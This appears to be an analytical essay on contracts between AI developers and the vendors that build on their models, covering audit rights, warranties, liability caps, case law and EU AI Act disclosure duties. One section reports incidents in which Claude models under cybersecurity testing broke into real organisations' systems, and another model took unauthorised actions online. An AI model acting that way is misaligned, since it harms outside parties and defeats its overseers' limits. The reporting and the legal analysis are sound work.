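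An impact assessment may be the vendor's best way to get actual results from at least one kind of test. The assessment for the bank's assistant should cover whether one customer could trick the model into revealing another customer's details. If the developer has tested its model for such leaks, the results are directly relevant, and refusing to discuss them would be hard to describe as reasonable assistance. The developer might still send only a link to the system card. The vendor would have a weak case for requesting results from tests for fraud or weapons knowledge, which are further from the clause's purpose.

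Neither addendum mentions financial regulators. A bank whose assistant supported a critical function would have to negotiate separately for the access and cooperation that SYSC 8 or DORA requires.

A duty to notify customers of model changes would help them check the claim about the version now served. OpenAI's 2025 Services Agreement requires it to notify customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". That doesn't cover an update that makes the model more willing to help fraudsters, which doesn't reduce functionality and may well improve it. Anthropic's Commercial Terms don't require it to notify customers of model updates.

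Developers ask customers for much more information than they give. Customers must answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also let it designate "Covered Models", for which it may keep customers' inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if it had promised a customer not to retain them. Developers need such access to catch misuse, but customers have no matching right to examine the developer's tests.

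### Security breaches and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic promises to notify customers of a security breach within 48 hours of becoming aware of it. Its definition covers breaches of its security that lead to the loss, alteration, destruction or unauthorised disclosure of customers' personal data, or to unauthorised access to that data. OpenAI uses nearly the same definition but promises notice "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. However, OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require its suppliers to report even suspected incidents within 48 hours.

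Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much these definitions leave out. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The incidents dated back to April, according to *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026).

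The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides a piece of data in a practice network and the model tries to break in and find it. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left a connection open. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. Two of the three organisations whose systems they entered didn't know until Anthropic told them.

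In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which its first search had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that incident, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

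Anthropic probably did not have to tell the vendor about any of this, because the clause covers only security breaches that affect personal data customers submitted through Anthropic's services. The models entered other organisations' systems, and Anthropic found no evidence that they had exposed sensitive information. Even if one of those organisations was an Anthropic customer, the clause wouldn't cover data on that customer's own servers. A test environment that lets a model onto the open internet has arguably suffered a breach of security, but the environment was Irregular's, so one could also dispute whether the security was Anthropic's.

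So on the facts disclosed, the 48-hour notice period never started. A broader definition alone would not have led to prompt notice, because the period starts only when Anthropic becomes aware of a breach, and it learned of these incidents months after the first one. An audit in June would also have missed them, unless the auditor had persuaded Anthropic to include its cybersecurity test transcripts in a data protection audit.

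A vendor about to give its assistant access to a bank's systems would have wanted to know about the incidents Anthropic discusses in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Customers learned of them from blog posts, at the same time as everyone else, because Anthropic chose to publish them. Anthropic explains that the models ran without the cyber safeguards it adds to its released models, so the incidents show what the underlying models may do without those safeguards, but not how a customer's assistant would behave.

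To cover such incidents, a clause would have to define them by what the model did. It might require notice of "any event in which a model escapes a test environment or enters a system without authorisation, whether or not customer data is affected". It should also require the developer to search its test transcripts regularly, because a duty to report only the incidents it knows about gives the developer no reason to look for others.

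### Limits on the customer's own testing

If a developer won't show its tests, the vendor might want to run its own, but the terms restrict this too. Anthropic forbids customers to reverse engineer or duplicate its services. OpenAI defines reverse engineering more fully, to include extracting the model or trying to discover its source code or underlying components. These rules protect the developer's valuable property, and they needn't prevent a vendor from sending the model questions and grading the answers.

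A more difficult restriction is that OpenAI's customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". To find out whether a fraudster could talk the assistant into helping, the vendor has to imitate the fraudster and try to get past the safeguards. Read literally, the clause allows only tests that the safeguards block, so the vendor could confirm that they stop clumsy attempts but not discover whether a skilled one would succeed. OpenAI may suspend a customer that breaks the rule. The customer also loses its contractual protection against claims for indirect losses, though the overall cap still applies. OpenAI may not want to punish honest testing, but a careful vendor would get written permission first.

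### Warranties, disclaimers and the liability cap

A customer that can't inspect the tests could settle for a warranty that the developer did them properly. Neither company's standard terms include one. Anthropic warrants that it has authority to enter into the contract, and that doing so won't violate its "corporate rules". Lawyers would normally take that phrase to mean the rules on how a company governs itself, though a customer might argue that it includes Anthropic's published safety policy. Anthropic otherwise provides its services "as is", meaning with whatever faults they have, and disclaims any warranty that they suit a particular purpose.

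OpenAI gives a more useful warranty. It promises that its services will conform in all material respects to their documentation, which it defines as any documentation it provides to the customer or makes public. That definition seems broad enough to include a system card. If so, a customer could complain when the model it receives behaves materially worse than the card describes. The warranty would be less help if the card accurately described an inadequate test, or if OpenAI had never run a test that the card reports. The warranty covers how the service performs, and a service can't easily fail to conform to a statement about past events.

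Anthropic's Commercial Terms state that they are the parties' entire understanding and supersede all others, so a system card or a salesperson's assurance doesn't become a term of the contract unless the parties write it in.

Both companies also make customers responsible for checking whether the model's answers suit their purpose. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers who use the company's agentic features responsible for the agents' actions and for overseeing them as the task requires. Customers therefore have to judge how closely to supervise an agent without the test results that would help them.

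If something goes wrong, both developers normally limit what they pay to the fees from the previous twelve months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Suppose that the vendor pays $60,000 a year for the model. The assistant coaches a group of fraudsters, and the bank recovers $2 million from the vendor. The vendor could recover at most $60,000 from the developer, and only after proving that the developer broke some term of the contract and that the loss was direct. (Such a cap does little to make a developer test more carefully.)

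OpenAI and Anthropic make different exceptions to these limits. OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which could help a customer that proved OpenAI had knowingly misreported its tests. It also accepts liability for indirect losses, up to the cap, if it fails to maintain its security measures, but it makes no such exception for failures in safety testing. Anthropic lifts its limits only for its duty to defend customers against third-party claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property. Courts in most countries won't enforce a cap on a company's liability for its own fraud.

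Trial products have even weaker terms. Anthropic limits its liability for them to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for them and warns that it hasn't applied the same security measures and auditing to them. A vendor that builds on a preview of a new model therefore has the weakest contractual protection, even though outsiders have had the least time to examine that model.

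### The promise to comply with the law

An ordinary clause in Anthropic's Commercial Terms, on compliance with the law, could do more for safety testing than the rest of the contract. Anthropic promises to comply with the laws that apply to it in providing the services, and the customer promises the same in using them.

A statute may require a developer to evaluate its models for serious risks, as the EU AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose AI models. If the developer doesn't carry out the evaluation, a regulator may fine it. Under this clause, the developer has also broken its promise to every customer. A customer can then bring a claim, much as it could under the testing warranty that Anthropic left out, even if the statute itself gives it no right to sue.

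The right to terminate for breach adds little, because Anthropic's customers can already leave at any time. Damages are subject to the cap. The most valuable result of a claim might be access to documents. Disputes go to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for European and British customers and in San Francisco for the rest. The arbitrator can order a party to produce evidence, so a customer with a credible claim might obtain test records that it could not get through the audit clause.

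A customer would need grounds for that claim, however, and without access to the records it will rarely have any unless a regulator, journalist or whistleblower finds the problem first. The clause also covers only laws that apply to the "provision" of the services. A developer could argue that a duty to test during training applies to building a model rather than providing it, although that would be difficult to maintain about a duty that must be met before or during sale. And the promise extends no further than the law, so if the statute requires tests only for weapons knowledge, the clause does not help a customer worried about bank fraud.

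OpenAI makes no general promise of this kind in its 2025 agreement. It must still obey the same statutes, but a customer that wants to enforce them through its contract has to negotiate for that clause.

### What larger customers negotiate

Negotiated contracts are mostly unpublished because both sides usually treat the terms as confidential. A few become public through lawsuits, securities filings or public procurement, but these are not a representative sample. Too few contracts are public to estimate reliably how often AI contracts grant audit rights over safety testing or include a warranty of compliance with the law. Lawyers who report that such terms are becoming common may be right about their own clients, but those clients are the customers most likely to ask for them.

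The US government's version of the OpenAI agreement is an exception because anyone can compare it with the standard one. The government got better terms. OpenAI must report personal data breaches within 72 hours, can't materially change the agreement unless both sides sign, and can't make the government go to arbitration or indemnify OpenAI. The liability cap no longer applies to fraud, or to death or injury caused by negligence.

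The audit clause, however, is the same as in OpenAI's standard addendum. It still covers only the processing of personal data, and only as far as data protection law requires. The government may not have asked for more, or OpenAI may have refused. The government obtained many of its changes because, according to the agreement, some of OpenAI's usual terms are inconsistent with procurement law. A bank that asks for safety test records has no similar law to rely on.

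## What does a developer's promise prove if the customer cannot check it?

A vendor that can't get a developer's test records may still get a promise that the tests took place. The developer reveals no secrets by signing, so it has less reason to refuse. Suppose the bank's vendor has grown, pays the developer $300,000 a year, and can ask for terms that the standard contracts leave out. The promise's value then depends on what kind it is and on what happens to the developer if it lies.

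### Five kinds of promise

| Promise | What the developer agrees to | What the deployer gets if the developer lied or broke the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty | A stated fact is true, such as "we ran these tests on this version" | Damages for breach of contract, normally up to the cap; sometimes a right to terminate |
| Covenant to test | It will do something later, such as repeat the tests before each update | The same, and possibly an order to run the tests |
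| Attestation | An officer signs a statement that the tests took place | Evidence for a claim of misrepresentation or fraud; damages for breach only if the contract makes the statement a warranty |
| Indemnity | It will pay for specified losses, such as claims by people whom fraudsters cheated | Payment of those losses, usually whether or not anyone lied |
| Duty to disclose results | It will hand over the test results | An order to produce them; damages are hard to prove |

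Contracts often combine different kinds of promise. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, a set of samples from 2024, includes a clause for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models. The supplier warrants that it has complied with Article 55 of the Act, promises to keep complying, and agrees to confirm this on request. Article 55 includes a duty to evaluate the model, but the clause doesn't require the supplier to share any results, so the confirmation could be one sentence long.

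An indemnity is no evidence of testing, because a rich developer may prefer paying claims to running tests. But it gives the developer a reason to test even if nobody could catch it lying about its tests. If skipping $2 million worth of tests adds $3 million to the claims it expects to pay, testing is cheaper.

A different advantage of a duty to disclose is that the vendor notices a breach as soon as the results fail to arrive, whereas it can't tell a false warranty from a true one until something goes wrong.

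### A warranty that covers all five claims

The testing warranties that lawyers suggest tend to be broad. Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Technology Contracting* (2025) says that a deployer may want the developer to warrant that it built the system "in a responsible manner", with appropriate testing for discrimination, accuracy and robustness. In another of the Society for Computers & Law samples, the supplier of a high-risk system warrants that it tested the system before delivery to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. A developer that tested its model by putting each request to it once, in English, could sign either warranty in good faith.

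A warranty that covers the five claims separately might read:

> The Developer represents and warrants, on signing, at each renewal and before it serves the Customer any new version, that:
>
> 1. it completed every evaluation listed in Schedule 1 before release;
> 2. it ran them on the version named in Schedule 1, with the safeguards described there, and it serves that version to the Customer;
> 3. it followed the methods in Schedule 1, including the languages, the number of attempts and the length of conversations, and knows of no flaw in them that would hide the failures they were meant to find;
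> 4. Schedule 2 contains all the results, including those of failed and abandoned tests, and leaves out nothing whose absence would make it misleading;
> 5. it has read the description of the Customer's system in Schedule 3 and, except as stated there, knows of no reason why the results would not hold for that system.
>
> A senior officer who has checked the test records will sign the statement each time. No limit on liability applies to a statement that the Developer knew to be false or made without caring whether it was true.

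The officer can confirm points 1 and 2 from dates and version numbers. Point 3 avoids the word "adequate", whose meaning the parties would dispute, but this makes the warranty only as good as the methods listed in the schedule. Point 5 covers only what the developer knows, because a promise that the results will hold regardless of what happens would in effect be insurance, and the developer would charge for it as such or refuse.

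The vendor would also want a covenant requiring the developer to warn it of changes. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues), a set of template contract terms for corporate buyers, includes a duty to notify the customer promptly of any material change to the model, including significant retraining. Its notes add that a customer harmed by a change should be able to stay on the old version for a reasonable period or leave without penalty. The right to stay on the old version would let the vendor wait for the new attestation before switching.

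### What it costs a developer to lie

In this invented example, testing a new model costs $2 million. Fifty customers each pay $300,000 a year and hold the warranty. The developer has struck out the last sentence and capped its liability to each customer at a year's fees. It skips the tests and signs anyway. The chance that a customer finds out and proves it is 10%.

- Expected penalty per customer: 10% × $300,000 = $30,000
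- Expected penalty for fifty customers: 50 × $30,000 = $1.5 million

Lying saves the developer $2 million and costs it $1.5 million on average, so a developer that cared only about money would lie. The $1.5 million is a high estimate, because it assumes that every customer lost at least $300,000 and claimed it. If only ten customers did, the expected penalty is $300,000.

In general, a developer saves money by lying if the number of claimants, times the chance of proof, times what each can recover, is less than the cost of testing. If all fifty claim, testing is cheaper once the chance of proof exceeds about 13% or the cap exceeds $400,000. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends "supercaps", which multiply the ordinary cap for certain kinds of harm. A supercap of three times the fees would raise the expected penalty to $4.5 million,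 if the losses were that large.

The number of customers probably matters most. A warranty that one vendor negotiates for itself adds only $30,000 to the developer's expected penalty for lying. If the warranty were a standard term and a thousand customers had claims, the expected penalty would be $30 million, even with the original cap.

The expected penalty is higher if the cap doesn't apply to fraud. Suppose ten customers each lose $2 million, the amount the bank in the earlier example recovered from its vendor. Removing the cap then raises the expected penalty from $300,000 to $2 million, which equals the cost of testing.

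### Does a liability cap protect a developer that lied?

California's answer matters because Anthropic's standard terms apply Californian law to all customers except those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, whose contracts come under Irish law. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code says that contracts can't exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a limit on damages for wilful injury is as invalid as a complete exemption. A manufacturer had allegedly plotted to copy its client's barbecue sauce and sell it directly to the client's main buyer, and it relied on a clause that ruled out claims for lost profits. The opinion cites earlier Californian decisions that treat caps on damages as ineffective against fraud too.

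But Liu also held that caps remain valid for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one with bad motives. To recover more than the cap, the vendor must show that the developer broke a duty that exists apart from the contract, such as the duty not to deceive.

A signed attestation helps with this because the customer may be able to sue for fraud if it is false. In *Robinson Helicopter Company, Inc. v. Dana Corporation*, a case in the Supreme Court of California, Robinson had bought clutches from Dana that let a helicopter pilot land safely after losing power. In July 1996 Dana began grinding the parts to a different hardness without telling Robinson or the aviation regulator, and for fifteen months it kept sending certificates that they met Robinson's specifications. A jury awarded Robinson about $1.5 million in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages for fraud. The court rejected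 Dana's argument that this was only a breach of contract, holding that the false certificates were a separate wrong. It put some weight on the danger to people in helicopters, so a vendor that had only lost money to fraudsters might have a harder time.

Silence is harder to sue over than a false certificate. The same court dealt with concealment during a contract in Corrigan's opinion in *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2024). The law firm Severson & Werson explains that the victim must prove the fraud independently of the contract's rights and duties, and must show that it faced a risk beyond what the parties could reasonably have contemplated when they signed. A vendor that had negotiated a testing warranty could hardly claim it never contemplated that testing might not be done, so it is better off with a new signed statement for each version than with a general duty to disclose.

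English law protects the customer well at the start of a contract and less well afterwards. Under the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, a customer that signed because of a false statement can claim damages unless the developer proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. This helps a customer that cannot see the developer's records, because once the customer has shown that the statement was false, the developer has to produce evidence of what it knew. The customer may also be able to cancel the contract, and a clause restricting these remedies has no effect unless the developer shows that the clause is reasonable.

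The law is less certain on false statements about later tests. Roger ter Haar ruled on a dispute about test data in *Innovate Pharmaceuticals Limited v University of Portsmouth Higher Education Corporation* (2024). The university had studied a liquid form of aspirin as a possible treatment for brain tumours. Innovate, which owned the drug, alleged that the lead researcher had dishonestly manipulated the data, and claimed more than £100 million under a contract that capped liability at £1 million. According to CMS's *TCC upholds exclusion of liability for fraudulent breaches of contract*, the judge accepted that nobody can exclude liability for their own fraud in getting someone to sign a contract. But he thought a cap could cover fraud in carrying out a contract, depending on its wording, and that this cap did, apart from an exception for fraudulent misrepresentation.

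Haynes Boone's *The Sky Isn't the Limit* points out that these remarks didn't decide the case, because the judge found the researcher had not been dishonest. CMS regards the part about a party's own fraud as unprecedented and hard to reconcile with an earlier statement in the House of Lords. A later court may well disagree with that part, but a vendor drafting a contract now should assume the cap might hold.

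Suppose the developer was truthful when the vendor signed, but in the second year skips the tests on a new version and says nothing. In England, the vendor would have a claim for breach of the covenant to test, but the cap might apply however dishonest the developer was. If an officer signed a false statement and the vendor renewed because of it, the vendor could argue that fraud had induced a new contract. CMS advises parties to expressly exclude intentional and fraudulent breaches from the cap, as the last sentence of the model warranty does.

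### How a false promise comes to light

The 10% chance of proof is the least certain number in the example. Robinson discovered the problem because clutches cracked. Parts from the fifteen months failed at a rate of nearly 10%, against 0.03% for those made before, and Robinson could trace them to Dana by their serial numbers. An AI model's failures are harder to trace to missing tests. If the assistant coaches a fraudster, the vendor will have the transcript, but well-tested models also fail sometimes. To prove that tests were skipped, the vendor would need a pattern of failures that the listed tests would almost certainly have caught, or the developer's internal documents.

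Litigation can supply the documents, sometimes by accident. The barbecue sauce company learned of the alleged plot from emails it found in a separate lawsuit about sriracha sauce. A developer that skips its tests will also have messages about the decision, and if a court orders it to disclose them in any lawsuit, everyone could learn that it lied. Private arbitration makes this less likely, because other customers may never hear what one of them proved. Anthropic's arbitration clause also makes customers give up class actions, so fifty customers with the same complaint would each have to file a separate claim. Some wouldn't bother if they had to spend $200,000 on lawyers to recover at most $300,000.

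A whistleblower can expose a false promise without a lawsuit. The evaluators know whether they ran the tests, and so do the engineers who were waiting for the results. To lie about whether testing happened at all, a developer would need quite a few people to stay silent. Fewer people would notice if a summary left out some bad results from tests in Polish.

Once the lie is public, the developer may lose more in business than in damages. If half of the fifty customers left for a year, it would lose $7.5 million in fees. At a 10% chance of exposure, this adds $750,000 to the expected cost of lying, for a total of $2.25 million, more than testing would cost. The added cost is much smaller if customers have no other developer to switch to. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also pursue companies for deceptive statements about their products without waiting for a customer to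 prove a loss.

### What a signature is worth as evidence

The vendor wants to know how likely it is that a developer that signed did the tests. This depends on how many developers would have signed without testing, which in turn depends on everything that deters them from lying.

Imagine 100 developers, of which 80 test their models and all 80 sign. If lying is cheap, 18 of the other 20 sign too. The vendor then has 98 signatures, 80 of them honest, so a signature raises the probability of testing from 80% to about 82%. If lying is dangerous and only 4 of the 20 sign, 80 of 84 signatures are honest, and the probability rises to about 95%. This is Bayes' rule, which in symbols, with *T* for tested and *S* for signed, is:

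P(*T* | *S*) = P(*S* | *T*) P(*T*) / [P(*S* | *T*) P(*T*) + P(*S* | not *T*) P(not *T*)]

- Cheap lies: (1 × 0.8) / (1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82
- Dangerous lies: (1 × 0.8) / (1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95

So the same wording can be nearly worthless or fairly convincing as evidence. A vendor that gives up the fraud exception for a lower price also loses most of what it could have learned from the developer's signature.

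In this example, a refusal to sign would prove that the developer hadn't tested, which is unrealistic. Honest developers refuse too, because their lawyers dislike open-ended liability or because the standard terms contain no such promise. Suppose only 24 of the 80 developers that tested sign, along with 1 of the 20 that didn't. A developer that signs then has a 96% chance of having tested. But 56 of the 75 that refuse also tested, so a refusal lowers the probability only from 80% to about 75%. The vendor should therefore give a refusal little weight.

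A vague promise is much weaker evidence. Suppose that half of the 80 testers used methods good enough to catch a persistent fraudster. All 80 think their testing was "appropriate" and sign a warranty that says so, and 18 of the developers that didn't test sign it too. Only 40 of the 98 signers used good methods, or about 41%, compared with the 40% the vendor would have guessed without any warranty. Now suppose the warranty specifies conversations of forty messages in twenty languages. Developers with weaker methods must lie or refuse to sign. If all 40 with good methods sign and only 8 of the other 60 do, about 83% of the signers used good methods.

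### Compensation and verification

Lawyers who recommend these promises mostly know that customers can't check them. National Law Review says customers need warranties because AI models are opaque. Bridge and colleagues call warranties "the primary enforcement mechanism" for restrictions that are hard to verify technically. They are writing mainly about suppliers' use of customer data, but customers have the same difficulty verifying tests. They advise combining warranties with indemnities, audit rights and a right to terminate.

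Part of the case for such promises is about who should pay for losses. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, which deals with work that suppliers produce using AI, argues that the party best placed to understand and control a risk should bear it. For pre-release testing, that is clearly the developer. The vendor is responsible for its instructions to the model, and a fair contract would divide the losses accordingly.

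Promises may also change what a developer does internally. An officer who has to sign a statement about a particular version, with no cap on liability if it is knowingly false, will probably ask to see the test log first. If the log has a gap, someone may fill it before release, and the customer benefits without checking anything. This seems to me the best argument for attestations, but it depends on the officer taking the signature seriously. The certificates that went out with Dana's clutches show that a company can keep signing for more than a year after the certificates stop being true.

 

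The objection is that compensation after a loss isn't verification. The bank has to decide whether to launch the assistant before anything has gone wrong, and a right to damages doesn't help it predict whether the model will coach fraudsters. The money may not reach the people who were cheated, and a small developer may not have it. A customer may not even be able to use its right to leave. Dana was the only maker of the clutches Robinson needed, so Robinson had to keep buying from it, on assured payment terms, while the two argued over who was to blame.

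The objection is right about warranties and indemnities, which mostly matter after a loss. It is weaker against a duty to disclose results, because the vendor can make launch conditional on receiving them. If the developer will sign the warranty but won't supply Schedule 2, the vendor finds that out before any of the bank's customers have used the assistant.

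## What does the law require developers to tell the companies that build on their models?

The law may entitle a vendor to some of a developer's test results even if the developer won't disclose them voluntarily. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their evaluations but reserves most of the documentation for public authorities. California and New York require the largest developers to publish information about their safety testing, and leave enforcement to the state.

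Under the AI Act, the developer is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", one that can do many tasks and go into many different systems. The vendor is a "downstream provider" because it builds the model into its own product, and the bank is a "deployer". The developer must give the vendor information about the model. It doesn't have to give the bank any directly, unless the bank itself builds something on the model.

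### What authorities receive and what vendors receive

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the Act's current text, requires developers to prepare two sets of documents. The first describes the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". Developers must give it, on request, to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The second set goes to companies that intend to build on the model. Annex XI, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, lists the minimum contents of the first set, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists those of the second.

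| Item | Annex XI (authorities) | Annex XII (companies building on the model) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of building the model into a system | Yes | Yes |
| Links with other hardware and software, software versions, maximum input and output size | No | Yes |
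| Type, origin and curation of the training, testing and validation data | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and scope of the data, how the developer obtained it, checks for bias and unsuitable sources | Yes | No |
| Design of the model and its training, with reasons | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results | For models with systemic risk | No |
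| Adversarial testing, fine-tuning and other adaptations | For models with systemic risk | No |
| How the software components fit together | For models with systemic risk | No |

Only the authorities get evaluation methods and results. Annex XI does not list results for less capable models, but Article 53 requires the documentation to include them, so the authorities can still request them. The vendor gets some information about the data used for testing. For example, it might learn that the developer's own staff wrote the test requests, but not how often the model complied with them.

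Annex XII is only a minimum, however, and the vendor can argue that Article 53 entitles it to more. That article also requires the documents to give the vendor "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act. A vendor that doesn't know the model writes fraud scripts in Polish arguably doesn't understand its limitations. The developer could reply that it can describe a limitation without giving a test score, and that Article 53 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. It might write that safeguards "may be less reliable in some languages", which is true but too vague to help a vendor decide whether to launch in Poland.

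### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. The code includes a *Model Documentation Form* with checkboxes showing who receives each item. Developers give vendors the items marked for them without waiting for a request, but authorities have to ask for theirs.

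| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Vendors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model name, versions covered, release date, intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Exact figure | Range | Range |
| Type, origin and curation of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data, including test data | Yes | Yes | No |
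| Training process and reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integration instructions, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Any extra material on offer, such as evaluation code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation results | No entry | No entry | No entry |

Vendors don't receive the evidence of authenticity, but for a model that runs on the developer's servers, this matters little for verifying the version now served. The form's example of such evidence for these models is the web address of the service, which the vendor already has. The list of versions is more useful, because the vendor can ask why the developer is serving a version that isn't on it.

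The form has no entry for evaluation results because the Code covers them separately, in its chapter on safety and security. The *Transparency Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the part of the Code that includes the form, has a more promising term for vendors. Developers that signed the Code must answer a vendor's request for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. This applies only to information the vendor needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, and the developer may still protect its trade secrets.

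A vendor would do best to ask a narrow question, such as which languages the developer used in its fraud tests and where the safeguards did worst. A developer would find that harder to dismiss as unnecessary than a request for all its test results. The vendor has this right only if the developer has signed the Code. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

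### Testing duties for the most capable models

The Act requires more of developers whose models have "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, these developers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

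This duty gives the vendor some reason to believe that testing happened, since a developer that skips testing breaks the law. It gives much less reason to believe that anyone tested for bank fraud. The Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but fraud against one bank's customers is very unlikely to count as one.

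Developers that follow the Code report their evaluations to the AI Office around the time of release. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive details. Information that authorities obtain under Article 55 is confidential, so the vendor sees at most the published summary.

### Written agreements for high-risk systems

Vendors have stronger rights when they build what the Act calls a high-risk AI system. A tool for selecting job applicants is high-risk, unlike an assistant that answers questions about cards. If the vendor also wants to sell the bank a tool that uses the same model to rank job applicants, the vendor must first manage the tool's risks, document how it works, and show that it is accurate and robust.

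A vendor needs the developer's help to comply with the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, paragraph 4 requires the vendor and any company that supplies a model or other part of its system to specify in a written agreement the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" for the vendor to comply fully. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools does not cover developers of general-purpose models.

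The EU strengthened this duty in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The list of suppliers now expressly includes those that supply AI models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new fine for breaches, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (Small and medium-sized companies pay up to the lower amount.)

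Whether the agreement must cover test results depends on what "necessary" means. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) proposes categories of information that suppliers may need to share, including the risks a supplier has identified, the scope of its testing, average performance, how much performance varies between contexts, and what may make it worse. With that information, the vendor would probably learn about the weakness in Polish. But Schnurr accepts that a vendor can in principle test the finished system's performance itself, so a developer could argue that its own results aren't necessary.

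Schnurr would let suppliers decline requests that aren't tied to a specific duty under the Act. He would also let them rule out high-risk uses in their terms, as long as they don't knowingly accept such uses anyway. The first limit is sensible for a developer with thousands of customers. With the second, a developer could avoid the duty by giving up high-risk business, and the vendor would have to find another model. (CERRE's members include Microsoft and Apple, which supported or contributed to the series of papers.)

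Article 25(5) also has a gap that favours vendors. It protects trade secrets against the duties in paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting error, because paragraph 3 doesn't require anyone to share anything. Schnurr points out that, according to recital 88 in the Act's explanatory introduction, suppliers shouldn't have to compromise their trade secrets. Recitals aren't binding, so a vendor could argue that the agreement must cover whatever is necessary, even if it is a trade secret, though a court might well reject that argument.

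A bank can also create a high-risk system by accident, for example by starting to use the card assistant to screen job applicants. The bank then takes over the legal duties of the system's provider, and the vendor must give it technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. These are the Act's most specific requirements on test information, but they apply to whoever first supplied the system. Here that is the vendor, which can't pass on what the developer never told it. A vendor can also avoid these requirements by stating clearly that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

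### Model terms and dates

The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for these agreements. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) reported in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the Office had not yet done so. The sentence that authorises the terms still refers to suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes", without the new words about AI models, though the Office could presumably treat a model as a component.

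Vendors will also have to wait for the duty to take effect. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment tool, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that if even one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A vendor that launches its recruitment tool in November 2027 may therefore have no legal claim to the developer's help for years.

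### What a recruitment tool's maker can't find out

Punzi and colleagues, a team of researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, considered the case of a vendor that uses another company's language model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. They turned the Act's high-risk requirements into 94 checks and 488 questions for the tool's makers to answer.

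Many of the questions are hard to answer about a closed model, meaning one whose developer doesn't release its code and data. One asks whether a tool's makers have identified events in third-party systems that could cause errors in their own, such as a model update that suddenly changes applicants' scores. Punzi and colleagues suggest that makers using an open model could supply reports of tests that catch such changes, while those using a closed one can control which version they use, prepare a fallback and watch for strange outputs. These precautions are sensible, but watching outputs catches a problem only after the tool has begun scoring real people.

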